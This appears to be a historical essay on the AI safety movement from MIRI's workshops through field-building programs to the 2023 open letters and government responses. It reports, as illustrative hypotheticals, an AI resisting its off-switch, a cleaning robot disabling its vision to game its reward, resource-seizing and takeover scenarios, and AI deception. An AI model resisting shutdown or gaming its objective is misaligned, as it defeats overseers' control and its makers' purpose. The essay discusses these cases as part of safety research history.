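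They also disagreed about whether MIRI's examples were believable. Yudkowsky described an AI whose makers conclude that it is safe after watching it make people happy thousands of times. But its actual goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can get a smile only by pleasing somebody, but once it is powerful enough, it covers everything with tiny smiling faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. Amodei found it odd that programmers would give such a crude goal to a machine that understood people so well. Yudkowsky replied that the makers would have misunderstood, not the machine, which could distinguish smiles from happiness perfectly well.

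In a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) summarized, Steinhardt suggested a way to avoid such arguments. He would start with the bad results of poorly engineered software, point out that people were relying more and more on autonomous systems, and ask how to prevent unacceptable errors as that reliance grew. Listeners would not first have to believe in a machine that improves itself until it dominates the planet. Steinhardt disagreed with some of the first claims he had seen on MIRI's website, but he thought the problem was really important.

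Muehlhauser had already drafted an article of this kind, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and agreed that most researchers would find the approach more compelling. But some people feared that it would lead researchers to work on things of almost no value. The workshops had given him a similar worry, that researchers who treated MIRI's problems as logic puzzles could spend all day on something that looked relevant but was useless for Friendly AI.

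Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had run into this difficulty in October, when Yudkowsky posed the problem of designing an AI that lets people switch it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this left out the hard part. A machine designed to stack blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. He wanted a machine that could plan well enough to recognize this and would still leave the button alone. They needed a long exchange to agree on what the problem was, even though Steinhardt was friendly and well informed. A stranger who had read only about trustworthy software would probably have solved the easy version and stopped there.

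Someone therefore had to explain the strange part of the problem eventually, but Steinhardt's approach was still the better way to open a conversation with AI researchers.

### Bostrom's book and Russell's conversations

Bostrom took the opposite course and addressed the strange part of the subject in *Superintelligence*, a scholarly book that Oxford University Press published in July 2014. MIRI's staff had spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts, and MIRI planned to promote the book to researchers and publish a reading guide.

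Bostrom argued that once machines match people they may soon far surpass them, and that the first to do so could gain a decisive advantage. He warned against assuming that such a machine would be kind or wise, because intelligence can serve any goal. Almost any goal would also be easier for it to achieve if it had more resources and nobody could interfere. In one of his examples, an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing equipment.

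The book reached influential readers outside the universities. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Stuart Russell had more influence with AI researchers. A Berkeley professor, he had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. He also described the danger in terms an engineer would recognize. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables in its environment, the system will often push the others to extreme values to improve its score. A factory controller told only to maximize output might use up a district's water, because nobody had included water in the objective. Russell compared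 this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it had heard that AI researchers were beginning to find the subject important and to ask, "What could my students and I do about it?" It credited Russell's discussions with researchers at AI conferences, as well as outreach by the university groups and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer organization led by MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

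This report was encouraging but second-hand, with no names or numbers. MIRI was trying to raise $1.7 million that year to develop the kind of research agenda these people were supposedly asking for. Earlier in 2014, MIRI had reported that many graduate students wanted projects on superintelligence strategy, but experienced professors were not yet "knocking down our door". Russell may have changed some professors' minds in the meantime, or the later report may have rested on a few conversations.

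### Why computer scientists had stayed away

Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend MIRI in 2012, was by now willing to fund work on the subject. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he called existential risks "a great opportunity" with far too little funding. But he thought many of the people who urged him to act multiplied a tiny probability by enormous stakes and never checked whether anyone was already working on the problem.

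His team began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists conversations in early 2014 with Russell; Tom Mitchell, who had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel; and Thomas Dietterich, who later became the AAAI's president. The team then heard that FLI was planning a conference on the subject, paused its investigation and attended.

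GiveWell therefore gave only a partial answer. It had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks and found those it met "largely unconvincing". It considered a discussion of Bostrom's book on Edge.org typical. Russell complained there that many critics were attacking the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and turns evil, while the serious worry was about a machine that competently pursues a badly chosen objective.

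Muehlhauser's explanation was that most AI researchers had never studied the question. He told Steinhardt that they would say AI was 300 years away, then admit that they had read nothing about it and were only guessing. Steinhardt thought their attitude was more reasonable than that, because people had a terrible record of predicting distant events and a researcher's next technical problem was usually the same whether human-level AI was 30 years away or 100. He also thought academics often put off problems they considered important until they had the tools to solve them. If Steinhardt was right, more books about the danger would do little to engage researchers, but a list of problems they could already work on might help a lot.

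### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's money

FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who had been warning about superintelligence. In the open letter that followed, the signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down.

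The movement had never had such prominent supporters. Signatories from universities included Russell, Dietterich, Mitchell and Yoshua Bengio. Those from companies included DeepMind's three founders; Norvig, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever of Google; and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the skeptical panel of 2009, also signed, as did Musk and Stephen Hawking.

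It is harder to say what the signatories had agreed to, because the letter linked to a long document on research priorities, with topics ranging from the job market to the law on self-driving cars. Superintelligence was one topic among many, and the passage on it quoted the 2009 panel, including the panel's general skepticism about an intelligence explosion. A researcher who rejected most of Bostrom's arguments could therefore sign the letter in good conscience.

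GiveWell admitted that it did not know how many signatories thought loss of control was worth researching, but argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories did think so, their expertise supported the worry. If they did not, they had signed without comment, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the question were not paying attention. The second half of this argument is weak, because somebody who signs a general appeal for safer software has not necessarily neglected the question. A signature that supports the same conclusion whatever the signatory believes is also not much evidence for that conclusion. The letter is better evidence that leading researchers no longer minded being publicly associated with the advocacy groups.

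Musk gave FLI $10 million that month for a worldwide research program. About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. Many applicants could propose to continue their existing work, because FLI invited proposals on proving that software meets its specification, machine ethics, unemployment and human control of AI. Still, money and a respectable label had attracted far more researchers in a few months than MIRI's workshops had in a year. GiveWell noted in August 2015 that the field still got very little attention from people with real expertise in machine learning.

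### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

By then Steinhardt and Amodei were GiveWell's scientific advisors on AI. In June 2016 they and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016), a list of workable problems of the kind Steinhardt had wanted. The six were researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had done some of the most productive work at MIRI's workshops.

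The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design, and used a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase if its makers rewarded it only for speed, or switch off its own vision if they rewarded it for seeing no mess. It might need more human supervision than anyone has time to give, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory where they are dangerous. For each problem, the paper reviewed earlier research and proposed experiments that a machine learning group could run with existing systems.

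"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned superintelligence mainly to say that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios. Its example of a robot that blinds itself closely resembles Yudkowsky's machine that wants smiles, which Steinhardt and Amodei had found implausible in 2013. Both machines satisfy the measure their makers chose but defeat its purpose. Researchers could test the robot's version of the problem on a computer right away.

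Other researchers have since cited the paper thousands of times. These citations are a better sign of engagement than the letter, because the researchers had to use the paper in their own work. They do not settle Muehlhauser's worry about relevance, since machine learning researchers already had their own reasons to study systems that fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Did the warnings help to start the race?

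Some of the people the movement reached in these years went on to build the technology it had warned them about. Altman, by then head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic of his company, so his word alone is not enough to support the claim.

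The movement helped DeepMind raise money at a time when few investors would have considered a company that openly aimed at AGI. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, The New York Times reported in 2023. Thiel invested, as did Musk and Tallinn, and Google bought the company in January 2014. The movement gave the founders an audience and access to a rich man who took AGI seriously, though it was not the source of their ambition, which Legg had held for years.

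The evidence about OpenAI concerns its founders' motives. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. That December Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI, with Sutskever as research director. They had accepted the warning about AI and concluded that they should build it themselves.

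Advocates had some reason to expect this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, which MIRI counted among its research for 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is tempted to skimp on safety to win, and the danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. OpenAI added another team to the race, and its founders started it because they distrusted Google.

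In the 2013 conversation, Karnofsky expected people to cooperate once they recognized that a technology was dangerous. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic and could not picture how everyone might learn to build a safe AGI unless somebody had learned to build an unsafe one years earlier. He also thought politicians would more easily understand a call for AI to fight terrorists than a call for Friendly AI. Yet he admired the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons and got Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. That warning led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

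Defenders of the outreach can reply that the race had other causes. Machine learning began producing striking results around 2012. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013, and Facebook set up its laboratory under LeCun the same year. Both companies could see commercial value in software that recognized pictures and speech, regardless of any theory of superintelligence. Musk's alarm also came partly from Hassabis, who was building AI himself. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Hassabis had told Musk, before Bostrom's book appeared, that AI could follow people to Mars.

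Another reply is that if someone was going to build AGI anyway, it was better to have builders who took the danger seriously. *Concrete Problems* came largely from Google and OpenAI, and it might not have existed if the companies had hired only people who dismissed the subject. This is a fair point about safety research, but Altman used the same argument to justify starting another company. It would be unfair to say that Yudkowsky got what he asked for, since he has condemned the founding of OpenAI.

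The charge is strongest when applied to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind might have found another first investor, but probably not quickly, and OpenAI's founding is hard to explain without the fear of superintelligence that Bostrom and others had spread. The case that advocates sped up AI as a whole is weaker, because it depends on how hard Google and Facebook would have pushed without such a rival.

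## 2015 to 2022: Recruiting researchers through grants, courses and fellowships

The conference and grants of 2015 had made safety research respectable, and its funders now needed people to do it. Some advocates wanted to use private conversations to win over the researchers who were making AI more powerful. Others thought this could never work on a large scale. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019. Most had well-paid work they enjoyed, and several prominent researchers had probably spent dozens of hours on the arguments without changing their minds. Researchers might also have found an organized campaign of such conversations odd, or even unethical. Much of the movement therefore looked for talented students, who had less to give up.

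Advocates call this work field-building, which means creating a research field through grants, courses, fellowships, conferences and jobs. They usually argue that a person who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on safety for life almost doubles what they could have done alone. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that many recent hires at safety organizations would do more good by recruiting others. *Now What?*, an essay on field-building, points out that if everyone did that, nobody would be left to do the research. The value of these programs also depends heavily on how many recruits would have joined anyway.

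### From a reading group to a job

Adam Kaufman went through almost every stage of the usual path into AI safety. He had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student club where he made most of his close friends. At a club retreat he talked to Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. Kaufman then won a place on MATS, a research fellowship, and spent it at Redwood. He took time off from university and stayed there. He thinks he might not have joined the field without the club.

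People often first encounter AI safety through a student group, a book or a website. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story at 14. He still expected to work in finance, and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague", until he spoke to 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge. The call put him in touch with people working in the field, and he decided he could try it without committing to it permanently. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead did three safety internships in a year and then joined Anthropic.

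Many people next take an introductory course, such as AI Safety Fundamentals, which BlueDot Impact now runs. Participants read assigned texts and discuss them in groups with a facilitator. In 2022, the organizers accepted 342 of the 450 people who applied for the alignment course, and each place cost £440. The organizers struggled to find enough facilitators and often did not know who had attended or done the reading. BlueDot has since recruited teaching fellows who each lead several groups, and it breaks up groups with poor attendance.

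Mentored fellowships are much harder to get into. Stanford students started one, MATS, in the winter of 2021 to 2022. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project under an established researcher, with a research manager to keep them on track. According to MATS's guide for applicants, they write a plan and finish by presenting a poster to members of the field. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places, according to MATS. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the rise in applications over three years at roughly twentyfold. In autumn 2026, MATS also added a track for people who want to found organizations or build the field, so some fellows will go on to recruit others.

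The last step in recruitment is a job, or a grant to work independently until the recruit finds one. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Seven years later, the charitable Long-Term Future Fund paid him to do safety research alongside his doctorate in machine learning. He said the grant removed his excuses about money and a stable career, and that he was encouraged that somebody would bet on him. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and concluded that nobody was testing AI models for deception. He founded Apollo Research to do that testing, with money from the movement's donors, and says it would not exist without MATS.

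### Prizes and a party at NeurIPS

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also tried to interest people who already worked in machine learning, without asking them to change jobs. It held a $65,000 contest to detect trojans, hidden flaws planted in a model to make it misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. It ran a workshop at NeurIPS for about $110,000, most of it prize money, and gave awards to researchers who added an appendix on existential risk to their papers. It also held a social event at the conference for about $15 per person.

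These events followed the approach of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, since a researcher could enter the trojan contest without having an opinion about extinction. CAIS expected small changes in what participants studied. It assumed, for instance, that scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered the contest would afterward move 2% of their research toward trojans. But it made such estimates by asking people who ran programs what they believed and then adjusting the answers for consistency. It recommended that future evaluations track participants' research and use a comparison group.

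### The money and the people

A team of 11 at Coefficient Giving funds recruitment and training, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and several university groups. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, counts more than $205 million in grants from the foundation since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". The two totals shouldn't be added together, because the grants may overlap and the recruitment team also works on other catastrophic risks.

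In 2022 the field gained a second very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He backed the Future Fund, which gave large sums to organizations, researchers and media projects. The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt later that year.

The number of full-time safety researchers is harder to establish. MATS had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. If the same share holds for later fellows, about 350 MATS alumni do such work. BlueDot's staff found 123 people from the 2022 course working roughly full-time on safety two years later. The programs' lists overlap. Of 647 people who had done one of nine fellowships, 139 had also done another.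 Even so, the numbers are large for a field that had only a handful of serious researchers when MIRI was holding its workshops, though they are small compared with attendance at NeurIPS.

Grants and courses produced only some of this growth. *Building the field of AI safety*, a review of the field's progress, attributes part of it to the rise of advanced language models. Applications to MATS increased most in the years when millions of people were trying ChatGPT, so recruiters may not have needed to persuade many of the applicants that AI mattered.

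### What participants credit

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. They named up to four influences without a list to choose from, and 60% named at least one program or organization that the foundation's recruitment team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Eleven per cent still named Yudkowsky's writing, and 4% named Bostrom's.

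The foundation found some of its respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and people may have been readier to mention a program when its funder was asking. The survey also missed people who had encountered the same influences but gone into other work, as did Muehlhauser's questions to MIRI's new donors and researchers. Still, the results are good evidence of how respondents came to this work. Clubs and personal advice mattered to more of them than any single author did, which fits Kaufman's and Nanda's stories.

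The alumni surveys leave out people who didn't reply. In 2024 MATS surveyed everyone from its first four programs, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, though that includes 29% who were working independently. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share would be about 36%. MATS now gives a figure of 80% for its older alumni, which suggests that few of them had left, but this figure comes from an advertisement for the fellowship.

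When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellow who becomes a better researcher adds to what the field can do, but a reference may only decide which of two able applicants gets a job.

### Would they have joined anyway?

BlueDot evaluated its 2022 course by looking up all 342 people it had accepted and sending them a survey. Eighteen had been working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were by early 2024, an increase of 105. The places had cost about £150,000 in total, so each additional worker cost about £1,400 if the course caused the whole increase, and more if some of them would have entered the field anyway.

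But 85 of the 105 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good jobs sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or made no plans, and the staff believe most of them would not be in the field without the course. Counting only those 20 raises the cost to about £7,500 per person. That would still be a low price for bringing someone into the field, but even this figure depends on how the organizers interpreted applications and survey answers.

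Many MATS fellows would have been doing similar work without the program. When MATS asked its winter 2023 to 2024 fellows what they might otherwise have done, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and 21% said working for a technology company on something else. Fellows could give more than one answer, so these shares may overlap. Kidd, who runs the program, argues that working independently is worse than it sounds. He says that without a program, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a city with safety organizations and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He agrees that an independent evaluation of the program would be better than an internal one.

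CAIS tried to quantify such judgments in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a model it published in 2023. Its unit is a year's work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. A professor's year counts as ten units and a doctoral student's as a tenth of a unit. For each year of a participant's career, the model multiplies the time spent on research by its relevance, the person's productivity, a discount for delay and the chance that the person is still in AI. It adds up the results over 60 years, adjusts for seniority and ability, and subtracts the total from the same calculation for a world without the program.

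In a simple example of the method, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They start work in two years and retire 60 years from now, after 58 years of research. CAIS assumes that without the program, their research would have had no relevance to safety. The benefit is therefore 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 research years, which is 58 research years per $1 million.

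CAIS's assumption about what would happen without the program is generous. The table applies the same arithmetic to less favorable cases. Its last column also uses the discount from CAIS's full model, which cuts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay because early work can shape a young field.

| What the students would have done without the program | Research years per $1 million | With a 20% yearly discount |
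|---|---|---|
| None would have worked on safety | 58 | 2.9 |
| Half would have done so anyway | 29 | 1.4 |
| Nine in ten would have done so anyway | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| All would have done so, but two years later | 2 | 1.0 |

Compared with recruiting someone for a whole career, helping a person start two years earlier is worth very little without the discount, but more than a third as much with it. BlueDot's claim about the other 85 people is therefore more important than it first appears. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon should care a good deal about helping committed people start earlier, while someone who expects it in 40 years should care mainly about recruiting people who would never otherwise have joined the field.

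CAIS then put its estimates for real programs into the full model, with these results:

| Program | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program for high school students | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |
| CAIS summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Safety club at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 340 |
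| Trojan contest | $65,000 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 29,000 |

For comparison, CAIS estimated that paying an exceptionally able scientist to work on trojans for a year would yield 170. This does not show that a party is 170 times as valuable as a scientist. CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee. One reader checked the code and found that it assumed the event made attendees' research about 25% more relevant to safety, which he thought was surprisingly high. CAIS may have underestimated the Atlas Fellowship, because the fellowship's organizers were too busy to check the assumptions, though CAIS says it leaned toward optimism where it was unsure.

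CAIS called its inputs first-pass guesses and found that reasonable disagreement about how relevant a line of research is could change a result a thousandfold. The model is therefore most useful for working out which assumptions matter. MATS ranks its applicants, so it could probably test the most important assumption by comparing the later careers of people who narrowly got in with those of people who narrowly missed. That comparison would come much closer to showing the fellowship's effect.

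### A closed community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues make the broader criticism that the field's recruiting and research reinforce each other. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine its forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The student then realizes that the same community is also shaping what companies, universities, reporters and officials think about AI.

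A club attracts students who find the argument plausible, a course keeps the most interested of them, and a fellowship picks among those. If most of the people who finish the fellowship think AI could cause a catastrophe, their agreement is weaker evidence than hundreds of independent judgments would be, though how they came to hold the belief does not show that it is false.

Others in and around the field worry about its dependence on a few donors. For example, METR, a group that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer reports that people generally seem to handle such ties in good faith, but that the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest.

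Donors can also affect which research gets done. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Some natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. In a 2024 paper, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the attraction by citing free pizza, students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

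Many people in the field accept part of this. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, lists insularity and too little independent thought among the mistakes the experts mentioned most often. But the interviews are also evidence against the stronger charge that the field is a "near-monoculture", a phrase Campos and Schiff quote from other critics. The experts disagreed about whether today's methods would lead to human-level AI. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. However, the interviewer looked for a range of opinion and spoke only to people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

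The main argument for insularity is that it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences need about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Defenders can also point out that the field did not choose to start outside the universities. Most academics dismissed it until recently, and American government agencies still show little interest in funding alignment research.

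These replies explain how the field became closed, but they are less convincing as reasons to keep it closed. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, so the field no longer has to rely on its own clubs for recruits or its own forums for readers. Speed may justify posting a result early, but it is a weaker reason for never showing that result to a skeptical specialist.

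### Recruits who make AI more powerful

A program can also fail by training people who go on to speed up AI development, though few seem to do so knowingly. One of the 72 people who answered the 2024 MATS survey was working to make AI models more powerful. By a rough count, about 30 alumni of nine fellowships, or 4.5%, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

Both counts include jobs on companies' safety teams as successes, though some in the movement would disagree. Several experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that supporting the leading companies had been a mistake because it fed the race between them. Safety work is also hard to separate from product development. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both better behaved and a better product.

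People who take these jobs reply that the companies have the most advanced models, and that many outsiders feel their work is less relevant without access to those models. But a safety researcher at a company may not be free to publish what she finds. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers.

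CAIS's model cannot show whether recruitment has done more good than harm, because the least useful research in its examples scores zero. A graduate who helps a company build a more dangerous system therefore counts the same as one who goes to work at a bank. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker accepts that recruitment can do harm by misrepresenting the field's ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to the wrong people, and she cites Bankman-Fried as a serious case. Her best guess is that the good has far outweighed the harm, but she calls this a personal judgment and does not show her calculation.

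## 2023: Open letters, world attention and organized opposition

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. People could now try a machine that could hold a conversation, write a computer program and pass an exam, which advocates had previously had to ask them to imagine. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023.

MIRI's staff became more pessimistic about the technology but more hopeful about politics. Some of them had not expected ChatGPT's first model or GPT-4 to be so good, and they now thought it more plausible that the world could build a fatal AGI with few further discoveries. MIRI (2024) also reported that ChatGPT seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without being dismissed. MIRI's leaders found officials and the public more receptive than they had expected.

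Yudkowsky was struck when friends told him that outsiders, on first hearing of the risk, simply suggested that perhaps nobody should build AGI. In March 2023 he made his case to the public in TIME, although in 1999 he had planned to address the public last and had hoped politicians would take no interest.

### Three appeals in nine weeks

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organized the Puerto Rico conference, acted first, releasing the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on March 28. The signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated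 media, and liability for harm. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people.

FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not apply to all AI research or to products already on sale, but many people still took the letter as a call to ban AI.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the letter's launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The total later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and FLI then began to verify new ones (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

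Musk brought publicity and suspicion. His foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021. He had also co-founded OpenAI, left on poor terms, and registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Readers could reasonably wonder whether he wanted the leading AI companies to pause so that his own could catch up.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. According to DatacenterDynamics, he called it "an improvement on the margin" but said it understated the danger. In TIME he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and a limit on computing power that would tighten as training methods improved. He argued that countries that joined the ban should be willing to bomb a data center in a country that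 did not, even at some risk of nuclear war.

That last proposal dominated the coverage. Vice objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical AI more than the nuclear war his own policy might start. He later answered that enforcing the treaty might never require bombing, as with other treaties backed by force. Yudkowsky's article still made it easier to portray the movement as fanatical.

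The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI on May 30. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

| | Pause letter | TIME article | CAIS sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Future of Life Institute | Yudkowsky alone | Center for AI Safety |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control | The death of everyone on Earth | Extinction |
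| Demand | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | An indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
| Who should act | AI companies, or else governments | Governments, by force if necessary | Nobody in particular |
| Names at launch | More than 1,100 | One | More than 350 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | Not applicable | All three signed |

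### What one sentence could do

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected fewer signatures for its *Statement on AI Risk* than FLI had for its letter, but the signatories were harder to recruit. Besides the three company heads, they included Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, professors from leading Chinese institutions, and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009.

Executives could sign the sentence without changing what their companies did. A company that paused for six months would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, whereas Sam Altman could agree that preventing extinction should be a priority and carry on training models. The sentence also gave people fewer reasons to refuse than the pause letter, whose signers had to accept, or overlook, a theory of what AI could already do, a threshold, a deadline and a list of policies. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical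 AI research at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

The wording does not explain every new signatory, however. Hinton was still at Google in March and did not want to criticize the company while he worked there. He resigned at the start of May and began giving interviews about the danger. CAIS also checked its signatories more carefully than FLI had at first. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it confirmed each one by email or personal contact.

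CAIS wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their concerns and to show them how many others shared those concerns. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to laugh. She can speak more freely once she has seen Hinton's and Bengio's names on a public list and knows her colleagues have seen them too. Including a policy demand would have made these aims harder to achieve.

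The drawback of the CAIS sentence was that its signatories had not promised to do anything, so they could keep building more powerful systems without breaking their word. By contrast, anyone could check whether the companies had paused as the FLI letter asked, and by the end of September 2023 they had not. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a concession to FLI.

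The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and TIME reported that June that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. But Altman had made the same claim about extinction in 2015, when he had no AI to sell, and Hinton had just quit his job. Marketing may have made it easier for some executives to sign, but it is a poor explanation for why professors did.

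### What governments did

The American and British governments moved unusually fast that year. Britain announced £100 million in April for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies in early May, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24. In July seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House.

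President Biden signed his executive order on October 30. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many operations at the time. The order defined the models of most concern partly by whether they could escape human control through deception, an old worry of the safety movement. Biden also told agencies to act on discrimination by algorithms, workers' rights, privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content. He did not order a pause or require companies to get a license.

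Two days later, Sunak opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to do the testing, and the governments commissioned Bengio to lead an international scientific report.

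### How much credit the letters deserve

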